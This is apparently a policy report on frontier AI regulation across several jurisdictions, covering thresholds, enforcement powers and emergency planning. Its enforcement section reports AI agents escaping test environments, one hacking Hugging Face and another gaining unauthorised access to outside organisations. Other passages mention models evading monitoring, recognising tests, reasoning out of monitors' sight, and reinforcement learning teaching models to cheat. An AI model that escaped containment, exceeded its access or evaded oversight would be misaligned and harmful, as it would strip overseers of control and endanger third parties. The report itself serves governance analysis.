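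California requires a large developer's published safety framework to explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. This is the clearest coverage of internal use in any of the five laws, but it depends on the compute threshold. McCandlish's statement was about released models, so outsiders can't tell whether the November model exceeds the threshold of 10²⁶ and is therefore covered.

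South Korea's Act addresses companies that provide AI or services built on it, so it seems to leave out a model that its developer uses only internally. China's measures expressly exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

### Small models and teams of agents

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which Prabhakar and colleagues cite as evidence that training after the first stage could produce strong reasoning. DeepSeek made R1 by further training its earlier model, V3. DeepSeek put this extra training at about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5 per cent of the amount used to train V3. The total compute used to train both was still far below 10²⁵ FLOP.

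Most laws count this later training, but counting it makes little difference when it uses so little computation. Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. A firm that repeated DeepSeek's method on an open-weight model would use far less than that, so it would normally avoid those duties.

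New York's bill, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also covered models made by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. This would have covered some small models distilled from frontier models, but not a small model that became strong through its own reinforcement learning.

None of the five laws counts computation at run time towards a threshold, though a model can become much more effective if it works on a problem for hours or tries hundreds of solutions and keeps the best one. The EU can still cover such a model because the Commission can designate it based on its capabilities, but California has no comparable mechanism.

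Teams of agents are even harder to cover. Copying a model requires no training, so 10,000 agents running on V3, a workforce the size of a large company, have the same training compute as one. Counting the computation they use at run time would not help much. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so if each agent wrote 50 tokens a second without stopping for a year, the team would use about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding V3's training compute brings the total to 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the EU's threshold.

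A law that regulates AI by its use could cover a team of AI agents that screened job applicants, but would probably miss one that did AI research. The World Internet Conference's definition of frontier AI is a better starting point because it includes systems in which several agents work together, and its boundary depends on tools, permissions and operating environments. Legislators could apply it by asking what a team can do without human approval, such as spending money or changing software on other people's computers.

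### Could perplexity replace training compute?

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a different measure. A language model learns by predicting the next token, and its loss is lower when it gives the correct token a higher probability. Perplexity expresses the same result in another form:

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token)

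perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8. Pachocki wants developers to use the measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards. They would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross any limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

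Loss has advantages over training compute as a measure. It reflects better methods as well as bigger computers. Developers can measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, so it can give a warning before reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve problems and act as an assistant. Unlike an exam, it also has no obvious point at which every good model gets full marks.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the proposal but identified three weaknesses in loss as a limit. The first is that it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's combined measure of capability:

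| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. The capability scores come from Anthropic, but its own models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, even though their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

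Kaplan also argues that a company could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing the final part of pretraining in a way that doesn't weaken the finished product. Customers wouldn't notice, because they pay for what the product can do. Making a model look weaker on a capability test is riskier, because the company has to sell a worse product or lie to its auditors.

His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's audits of four models that went through later training together, the largest, Fable 5.2, scored lowest for misaligned behaviour (2.67) and the smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored highest (3.19). This is weak evidence, as Kaplan accepts, because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. OpenAI, however,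 has a reasonable worry that a model with stronger pretraining can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to monitor.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity misses "at least half the picture" but is still useful. He also warns that scores depend on how a company divides text into tokens and what data it uses. For example, OpenAI's published losses are around 0.7 to 0.9, while Anthropic's are around 0.2 to 0.3. Regulators could not set a single legal limit for both companies without first requiring them to test on the same text in the same way.

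Kaplan has the stronger argument against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki didn't propose one, and both men want other measurements as well. Kaplan would add the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. For a legislator, perplexity is more useful as a figure that companies must report than as the test of which models a law covers. Officials could use a sudden drop in perplexity to choose which model to test next, even if that model had used little computation and the company had no plans to release it.

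A law could also limit a company's total effort instead of regulating individual models. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest restricting the computation that a company spends on making AI more capable. This would cover reinforcement learning and research done by AI agents, whether or not the company released anything. Deciding which work counts would be difficult. They would rather classify some harmless work as capability research than let companies relabel capability research as safety. That is sensible for a limit, but a regulator would have to settle many disputes.

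### How governments update the rules

The EU AI Act lets the Commission change the 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act, a binding measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. This is much quicker than passing a new law. The Commission's power to do this lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes renewal. A strict expiry date would instead force legislators to review the rule, but the rule could lapse while they were still debating its replacement.

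An EU panel of scientific experts can alert the Commission to an individual model that poses a concrete risk or should be labelled a systemic risk, and the Commission can then designate it. The panel needs evidence about the model before it can raise an alert, and it is least likely to have that evidence for a model in internal use.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, finished in July 2025, describes how companies can meet duties that the AI Act states only in general terms. Officials can revise the code without amending the Act. Companies don't have to sign it, but those that don't must show that they comply in another way.

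California relies on a review clause that requires its technology department, from January 2027, to recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Only the legislature can change them, so a correct recommendation could go unadopted for a long time. South Korea's government can change its threshold by amending the decree, without a vote in the National Assembly.

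### Fast guidance and slow law

Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026, about a year after companies began selling agents widely. It advises organisations to limit what their agents can access, test the agents before use and keep people accountable for them. Because the framework is voluntary, the government could publish it quickly, but careless companies can ignore it.

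The EU took much longer to cover general-purpose models. The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no specific rules for them, ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and rules for these models first applied in August 2025. Changing the finished Act was also slow. The Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties on high-risk systems were due to apply. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the package postponed those duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

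The Omnibus did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, so it matters less for frontier AI than the headlines suggested. It delayed other duties in part because the technical standards that companies needed to comply weren't ready. But the delay favored firms that had waited for one over those that had spent money to prepare on time, so firms will find the next deadline less credible.

Binding rules can also be introduced quickly. China published a draft of its generative AI measures in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August. The internet regulator and other agencies could issue the measures without a vote in the legislature, which also gave companies and citizens less chance to challenge them.

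Companies can fairly argue for stable rules because they plan large training runs months ahead, and a threshold that changed halfway through could impose duties they hadn't budgeted for. Uncertainty hurts small developers most because they can't afford lawyers to follow every revision. Flexible powers also let officials quietly weaken a rule after a company complains. But if a fixed threshold covers less over time, the certainty it provides mainly benefits companies that no longer have to comply.

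The most sensible division is for the statute to set the duties and the procedure for changing the threshold, and for officials to revise the threshold itself on a fixed schedule with several months' notice. In an emergency, officials could have the power to designate a single dangerous model more quickly, subject to later court review. The EU is closest to this arrangement. It would close the largest gap in its law if it also explicitly covered internal use, as California does.

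### Questions to ask of a country

1. Do binding rules cover a powerful model that its developer uses internally and never releases?
2. Can an official bring a model below the compute threshold within the rules because of what it can do, and how long would that take?
3. Do the rules cover a team of agents when each underlying model is too small to qualify?
4. Who can change the threshold, and has that body published a review of it in the past year?

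## Legal powers to inspect, restrict and stop AI systems

A rule that covers a dangerous model achieves little unless an official can enforce it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect the most advanced models, demand documents about them, fine their developers and keep them off the EU market. China's regulators can suspend a public AI service. The other six jurisdictions have no clear power to stop the release of a frontier model, though members of the US Congress have proposed one. None of the eight seems to have an AI law that expressly lets an official halt a training run.

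### From disclosure to a halt in training

Governments could use eight main powers over AI companies. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest, with the conditions that the European Commission has to meet.

| Power | What the Commission needs first | How fast it can act |
|---|---|---|
| Require disclosure | Nothing, because developers have a standing duty to document their models | At any time |
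| Demand information | A stated legal basis and purpose | By a deadline set in the request |
| Compel access for testing | Information that falls short, or a systemic risk to investigate | By a deadline set in the decision |
| Order corrections | A breach or, for measures to reduce risk, an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" | No fixed period |
| Fine | Proof of an intentional or negligent breach | After the company has had at least 21 days to reply |
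| Delay or block release | An urgent risk of serious damage, and what looks at first sight like a breach | No minimum period |
| Withdraw or recall | A judgement that the step is "necessary and appropriate" | No fixed period |
| Halt training | No express power | Not applicable |

*Article 91* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand information about an AI model. If that information is insufficient, *Article 92* lets the AI Office test the model or appoint outside experts to do so, after consulting a board of member states' representatives.

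In July, the Commission set out how such tests work in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission can ask for source code, the model's weights (its parameters) and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logs that would record what the testers do, which helps keep the test questions secret.

*Article 101* allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €30 billion could therefore be fined up to €900 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes a lower ceiling of 1 per cent for companies that withhold information or access. But the text of Article 101, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, applies the 3 per cent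 ceiling to those failures too. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and let the company's outside lawyers and experts see the file.

The interim measure is the most important power for dealing with a dangerous new model. The July regulation lets the Commission impose one before it opens formal proceedings, and expressly mentions keeping a model off the market. But the Commission adopted the regulation to set out "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fines, so a company could argue that the Commission gave itself a power that the Act never granted. The regulation also sets no expiry date for interim measures.

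*Article 93* lets the Commission "request" that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a company that ignores the request risks a fine. Recall works for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but nobody can retrieve an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

Companies can challenge any of these decisions in the EU's Court of Justice, which can also change the size of a fine, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. Under the EU treaties, a challenge doesn't suspend a decision unless the judges order it, so a blocked model would normally stay blocked during the case.

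### The first four months of EU enforcement

The Commission began enforcing these rules on 2 August, as it announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). For models on the market before August 2025, full enforcement begins in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler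 leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, and ignoring that can lead to a fine.

By October the AI Office was investigating two serious incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had volunteered documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The European Commission reports that on 9 October it also called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss models that had escaped control.

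The inquiry may show whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Constantin reports that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption excludes testing, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. If those lawyers are right, a company could have to explain a faulty product to the EU, but not an experiment in which a model hacked a European hospital. The Commission partly addresses this concern by requiring developers to notify it when they know they are building one of the most advanced models. This warns officials early but gives them no express power to stop the work.

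In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged the EU in an open letter to go further if necessary, with measures ranging from evaluations to market removal and fines. The Commission has not announced a fine or a forced withdrawal of a general-purpose model under the Act.

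The Commission's caution has some justification, because a regulator that has just gained its powers needs to learn how the companies work. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls dialogue with companies its "first tool of choice". Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, as a precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law applying to the largest platforms, but took about two more years to issue its first fine under the law, €120 million against X. That pace may be acceptable for misleading account labels, but it would be far too slow for a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

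Staffing may affect how often the Commission can do more than ask questions. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff to oversee general-purpose models by 2030.

### Weaker powers elsewhere

| Jurisdiction | Strongest power over a frontier developer under its AI rules | Maximum fine under those rules |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Keep a model off the market, or have it withdrawn | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
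| China | Suspend a service offered to the public | Set by other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data |
| South Korea | Order a company to stop or correct a breach | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| United States | State fines; no federal power specific to frontier AI | $1 million per violation in California, and $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
| Japan | Request information and publicise non-compliance | None for private companies |
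| United Kingdom | None specific to frontier AI | None |
| Singapore | None; the AI frameworks are voluntary | None |
| India | None; the AI guidelines are voluntary | None |

South Korea's AI Basic Act lets the science minister demand documents, send inspectors and order a company to stop or correct a breach. The fine for ignoring such an order is only $20,000, which a developer with annual revenue of $30 billion earns in about 20 seconds. The ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year before it started imposing fines. The fine therefore adds little pressure, though a company that wants to protect its reputation in Korea will probably obey anyway.

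In China, a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion has to file details of its algorithm and pass a security assessment. If the company later breaks the rules, the internet regulator can order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Companies can appeal to a higher authority or sue, but they have good reason to avoid a public dispute with a regulator whose approval they will need again.

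China may soon extend these powers. On 3 November its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). This could bring training and internal use, which the current measures exempt, within the law, but the announced plan creates no new powers.

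Without penalties for companies, Japan's government relies on publicity. This can work well on a company that sells to Japanese banks and ministries, but it does little to influence a foreign developer with few customers in the country, or one that expects to earn more from a release than it would lose in reputation.

In Britain, Singapore and India, officials have to rely on laws written for other purposes. For example, a data protection authority can punish the misuse of personal data. India's government can order internet companies to block an online service on grounds such as national security, as it did with TikTok in 2020. These laws may be powerful where they apply, but officials would first have to fit a dangerous model into a category such as a privacy breach or a faulty medical device.

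### What Congress could add

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and states set many of the binding rules, as Prabhakar and colleagues note. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours when people are in imminent danger of being killed or seriously hurt. New York will require reports within 72 hours. Neither state can order a developer to delay a release.

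Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the Great American AI Act, one of several federal proposals that appeared in 2026. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the draft in June. It would require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Companies that broke its safety requirements could owe up to $1 million a day. At that rate, a developer with revenue of $30 billion would take about two and a half years to owe as much as the largest fine it could face in the EU.

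In July the same sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which develops part of that draft. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) reports that an under secretary of commerce would write the detailed rules, assess incident reports and license independent auditors, whom the very largest developers would have to hire.

Senators have discussed a stronger plan that would require developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of some models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge these decisions in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, names the negotiators as John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar and reports that they were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

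Anthropic has also been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence.

| Measure | What it allows or would allow | Status in December 2026 |
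|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days of voluntary access for the government before other trusted partners get a model | In force, with no power to compel |
| September accord | Promises by AI executives, with no legal penalty for breaking them | Signed, voluntary |
| Great American AI Act | Fines of up to $1 million a day and a three-year override of state laws on AI development | Discussion draft, published in June |
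| FRONTIER Act | Federal safety rules, incident reports and licensed auditors | Introduced on 23 July and sent to two House committees |
| Senate plan | A government block on unsafe models, which companies could challenge in court, and an override of state laws | Under negotiation, with no text published by mid-September |
| Anthropic's bill | A block only after the government persuades a court, and an override of some state laws | Leaked draft; Anthropic promised to rewrite the override |

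The Senate plan and Anthropic's bill differ most in who has to go to court. The Senate plan would let the government act first and leave the company to sue, while Anthropic's bill would let the company release the model unless the government persuaded a judge in time. Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from a hasty or vindictive official, but the "imminent" test would be hard to meet for a model that might help somebody build a weapon months later.

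Either approach could face a constitutional challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code as speech. Courts have not settled whether that protection extends to a model's weights. They are also especially suspicious of orders that stop speech in advance. Judges might accept a narrow power tied to evidence of mass harm more readily than a general licensing system.

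State laws have caused the most bitter argument. The June draft would override state rules "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not rules on how people use or deploy them. According to a document from Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards. Supporters want one set of rules because developers sell the same model in every state. Roll Call reports that Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the override a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum.

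A federal override of state AI laws makes sense if the federal law is stronger than the laws it replaces. Replacing California's rules with a federal power to block dangerous models would probably make the country better prepared. If the federal law instead required similar disclosures, the override would make the rules consistent across states but stop states from adding anything stronger for three years, which is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

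These proposals are unlikely to become law soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills it has not passed will lapse. Democrats have won both chambers of the next Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors come from both parties, so they could reintroduce it, but the debate over state laws would start again under new leadership.

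### A dangerous finding one week before release

Suppose an American company plans to release a model in the United States, Britain and the EU. A week before the release, an outside evaluator finds that the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The company disputes the result and intends to release it anyway.

The EU's AI Office could demand the company's own test results on Monday afternoon. Under the July regulation, the company's time to respond would start on Tuesday, and it could ask for more. The Office could meanwhile consult the member states, demand access to the model and appoint experts from its scientific panel without a public call for candidates. A full trial with novices would take weeks, so by Thursday the experts could at best repeat the evaluator's test.

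On Friday the Commission could order the company not to release the model in the EU. It would have to show that the danger was urgent and that the company appeared to have breached the Act, most plausibly its duty to reduce systemic risks. The company might reply that this duty begins only when it puts the model on the market. The regulation explicitly mentions keeping models off the market, which favours the Commission, but the company could also challenge the regulation itself. The Commission could act in time if officials moved far faster than they have so far. The order would not affect the American release, and if the company published the weights there, Europeans could download them the same day.

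The United States has no federal AI law that would let officials order a delay. Federal testers could check the finding if the company had given them the model, and the White House could press the company to wait, which might well persuade it. If it didn't, the model would go on sale on Monday. California's attorney general could later seek a penalty if the company had broken its own published safety framework or misled the public about the risk, but the case could take months or years.

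Under the Senate plan, the government might be able to block the model by Friday, but under Anthropic's bill, government lawyers would have to convince a judge by then. Federal courts can issue temporary orders that quickly, but the company would argue that one evaluator's untested finding didn't prove an imminent catastrophe.

In London, the AI Security Institute could confirm the finding by midweek if it had access. Ministers could warn health and security agencies and ask the company to wait, but the company could still release the model on Monday without breaking any law on frontier AI. The inspection power the government proposed in October would help testers get access, but it would not by itself let ministers stop a release.

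### Should officials be able to block a model before it causes harm?

Regulators impose fines after the damage is done, and some damage is too large for any fine to repair. A company may also earn more by releasing a dangerous model early than it would pay in fines, particularly if its rivals are about to release something similar. A power to block the model before release avoids both problems. It also lets a cautious company delay without worrying that a less careful competitor will take its customers.

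The objection about error is serious because dangerous models are probably rare and quick tests are imperfect. Suppose that one new frontier model in 50 is too dangerous to release, and that a quick test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models but also flags 10 per cent of safe ones. Out of 50 models, it would flag on average 0.9 dangerous ones and 4.9 safe ones:

share of blocks that are mistakes = 4.9 ÷ (4.9 + 0.9) ≈ 84 per cent

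Blocking every flagged model would still be worthwhile if releasing a dangerous one did more than about 5.4 times as much harm (4.9 ÷ 0.9) as delaying a safe one. A two-week delay easily passes that test if the danger is a pandemic, but a permanent ban may not, because a safe model could have helped doctors or found software flaws before criminals did. Longer blocks should therefore require stronger evidence. The EU's interim measure rightly accepts preliminary evidence in an emergency, but it has no expiry date, so a block based on weak evidence could last a long time.

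Governments could abuse the power to restrict or stop AI systems. An official who can stop a model for safety reasons may be tempted to stop one that embarrasses the government or belongs to an unfriendly company. China's security assessments already combine safety checks with political censorship. The EU's grounds for intervention are broader than they need to be, since they include any "public interest covered by" the AI Act as well as health and safety. A law that listed a few specific dangers, such as biological weapons and loss of control, would leave less room for abuse. It should also require officials to publish their reasons, at least in summary.

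Capture is a subtler risk, in which a regulator gradually comes to serve the industry it oversees. The FRONTIER Act would have the largest developers hire their own auditors, much as banks paid the credit rating agencies that approved their riskiest products before the 2008 financial crisis. Government licences would help if the under secretary could withdraw them from lenient auditors. The EU regulation instead requires the Commission, before appointing an expert, to consider any contract the expert has had with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. This makes sense, but many of the best evaluators now work inside the companies under formal agreements, so a strict reading would exclude some of the people who know the models best.

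Industry groups worry most about cost and delay. In April, the technology trade association CCIA Europe called for "significant improvements" to the draft EU procedure in its response, *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). The final version includes protections for companies, such as confidentiality rules, the right to reply and a five-year time limit on fines. A developer that still found the process too burdensome could launch later in Europe than elsewhere, and Europeans would miss some of the benefits of new models. Obernolte and Trahan's draft limits the burden by applying its main duties only to companies with large revenues.

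These objections support limiting the power to block a model, but none shows that a government would be better off without that power. A reasonable design would combine the Senate plan with Anthropic's bill. Officials could immediately block a release for two or three weeks on preliminary evidence of a listed danger, and the block would then end automatically unless they persuaded a court to extend it. An official's mistake would delay the company by a few weeks at most, and the government would have time to test the model properly.

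### Questions to ask of a country

1. Can a named official lawfully stop the release of a frontier model within a week, and what evidence would that official need?
2. Is the largest possible fine big enough to matter to a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue?
3. Does an emergency block expire automatically unless a court extends it?
4. Has the government used any of these powers on a frontier developer in the past year, and how far did it go?

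## Government plans for AI emergencies

An AI emergency is a sudden event in which an AI system causes serious harm, or is about to, and the company responsible can't deal with it alone. China includes AI security in its national emergency plan. Britain has a system for checking whether it could respond to disasters, but it lists AI in its risk register as a slow-moving problem. The EU and two American states have concentrated on making companies report incidents. None of the eight jurisdictions seems to have published a plan setting out who would detect an escaped model, who would take charge and what they could order.

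### Six steps of a response

| Step | What happens | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody notices that an AI system is causing harm or is out of control | Monitoring by developers and cloud providers, and officials who can recognise a warning |
| Reporting | The news reaches the government | A legal duty to report, a short deadline and a contact point that answers at night |
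| Naming a lead agency | One agency takes charge | A written decision on which agency leads in each kind of emergency |
| Containment | The company or the government stops the harm from spreading | Legal power to order a shutdown, and contacts at the companies that would carry it out |
| Recovery | Hospitals, banks and other services start working again | Backups, manual procedures and money |
| Review | Investigators establish what went wrong and officials change the plan | Preserved records and an investigator independent of the lead agency |

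Some of this preparation requires few resources. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments choose a lead institution for each type of AI crisis now, and check which companies and allied regulators would help them respond. They cite Chatham House's finding that governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, although they needed the networks to be in place already.

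### Why risk registers fit AI badly

Governments usually decide which emergencies to prepare for by using a risk register, a list of possible disasters ranked by likelihood and impact. Britain has a classified version, the National Security Risk Assessment, and a public one, the National Risk Register. The latest public edition appeared on 14 July 2026. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), it covers 95 risks and scores each from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact.

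Planning around estimated likelihoods works for floods, because officials have long records of past floods, but it works badly for AI. Around 2021, Hilton told a House of Lords committee in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that the classified assessment left out emerging risks more than two years away and any scenario with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. Officials therefore needed a fairly accurate estimate just to decide whether to include a risk.

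The likelihood score for an AI risk can depend more on how officials average expert estimates than on what they know about AI. Suppose three experts put the annual chance of an AI system causing mass deaths at 1 in 20, 1 in 5,000 and 1 in a million. The third estimate on its own would keep the risk off the list. Using the mean of the three, the chance over two years would be about 3.3 per cent, which scores 3 out of 5 for likelihood, while using the middle estimate would give 0.04 per cent, which scores 1.

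The time horizon has changed since then, and the likelihood floor may have too. The government now looks five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards but still only two years ahead for malicious threats, which it says change faster. It is unclear which period would apply to a model that escaped in pursuit of a goal nobody gave it. Looking two years ahead also gives too little notice for preparations that take three years.

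Britain's experience before COVID-19 shows that listing a risk isn't enough to prepare for it. Pandemic influenza was at the top of the risk register, but officials expected any other emerging infectious disease to kill at most 100 people. The opening speaker in a House of Lords (2023) debate put the death toll from COVID-19 at about 211,000. Hilton found that the health department's influenza strategy did not discuss lockdowns. The worst case it planned for also depended partly on what was "reasonable for the NHS to plan for", so the government had adjusted the scenario to suit its capacity. The impact scale gave every event with more than 1,000 deaths the same top score, so it did not distinguish large disasters from enormous ones.

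The UK government has since admitted that it was not as prepared as it should have been. Its pandemic planning now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread. The government is also reviewing the whole method, partly to consider several scenarios for each risk, and plans to apply the lessons from 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).

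The register still classes AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge like climate change, rather than an "acute" one that needs an emergency response. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next edition would include loss of control. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the technology ministry's own AI risk register covers such scenarios (Cabinet Office, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The chronic label suits AI's effects on jobs or public trust, but not a model's escape, which happens at a particular time and place. AI agents broke out of test environments in 2026, so low likelihood can no longer justify leaving such events out of the register that emergency planners across the country use.

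### Planning by capability

Mengesha and colleagues propose starting from the capabilities a government would need, as defence planners have done for decades. Their method is to choose scenarios, rate capabilities against them, and apply a decision rule.

The researchers chose four classes of crisis and sorted the scenarios in each by three yes-or-no questions:

| Class of crisis | First question | Second question | Third question |
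|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do only a few actors have the AI capability? | Is the harm tangible? | Has AI begun to improve itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does somebody intend the outcome? | Is the user authorised to use AI this way? | Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Does somebody intend the outcome? | Is the user authorised to use AI this way? | Do only a few actors have the AI capability? |
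| AI and cyberattacks | Does somebody intend the outcome? | Do only a few actors have the AI capability? | Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three yes-or-no questions give eight combinations, and the researchers looked for a scenario to fit each one, choosing the most severe if several fitted. This produced just under 30 scenarios across the four classes. The aim is variety, because a plan based on a skewed set of scenarios will be skewed too. For example, a 2007 American list of emergency capabilities was based on 15 scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, so it overrepresented the capabilities a government needs after a terrorist attack.

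The researchers define a capability as an action on a target, such as "contain" applied to "computing power". Their list has 65. For each pairing of a capability with a scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions, which the researchers call gates:

- **Applicable:** does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- **Deployable:** could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
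- **Necessary:** would the response fail without it, because nothing else could take its place?

The rater then gives two scores from 1 to 3. One is for effectiveness, where 1 means no noticeable difference and 3 means changing the course of the crisis. The other is for side effects, which range from money and staff time (1) to harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger (3). Raters write down their reasons before they score. When scoring a capability, they assume that any earlier capability it relies on is missing and that any later one is in place, so that a strong related capability doesn't inflate a weak one's score.

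A government then picks a rule that reflects what it cares about and counts the scenarios in which each capability passes:

- **No-regret:** applicable, with effectiveness of at least 2 and side effects of at most 2
- **Decisive-only:** effectiveness of 3 and side effects of at most 2
- **Do-no-harm:** effectiveness of at least 2 and side effects of 1
- **Load-bearing:** necessary, with effectiveness of at least 2
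- **Worst-case:** the load-bearing test, counting only scenarios that threaten humanity's survival

This invented example has three capabilities and four scenarios. The first number in each cell is effectiveness and the second is side effects. A dash means the capability doesn't apply.

| Capability | Escaped model | AI-assisted pathogen | Attack on hospital networks | AI-assisted coup | No-regret count | Decisive-only count |
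|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring agencies together under one lead | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cut off computing power | 3, 2 | – | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Warn the public | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | – | 1 | 0 |

Bringing agencies together ranks first under the no-regret rule because it helps in three of the four scenarios and does little damage. It doesn't decide the outcome in any of them, so a government that wanted only decisive capabilities would rank cutting off computing power first. In the coup scenario, cutting off computing power fails both tests, because the plotters might use that capability against their opponents.

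### What the pilot found

The researchers have rated 13 capabilities so far and judged that a government would have to prepare 12 of them in advance. The gap between what a crisis would require and what a government could improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power, compared with 38 per cent for biology and 36 per cent for cyberattacks.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under every rule except the decisive-only rule. Under that rule, mobilising institutions passed in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while cutting off a model's deployment passed in 32 per cent, more than any other capability. Containment was also the only kind of capability needed in the worst scenarios but not in the less severe catastrophic ones.

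The high score for coordination is believable but not surprising, since nearly every crisis needs coordination and it rarely does harm. The result on containment is more useful because it suggests that a government which makes only easy, uncontroversial preparations will lack what it needs in the most dangerous cases.

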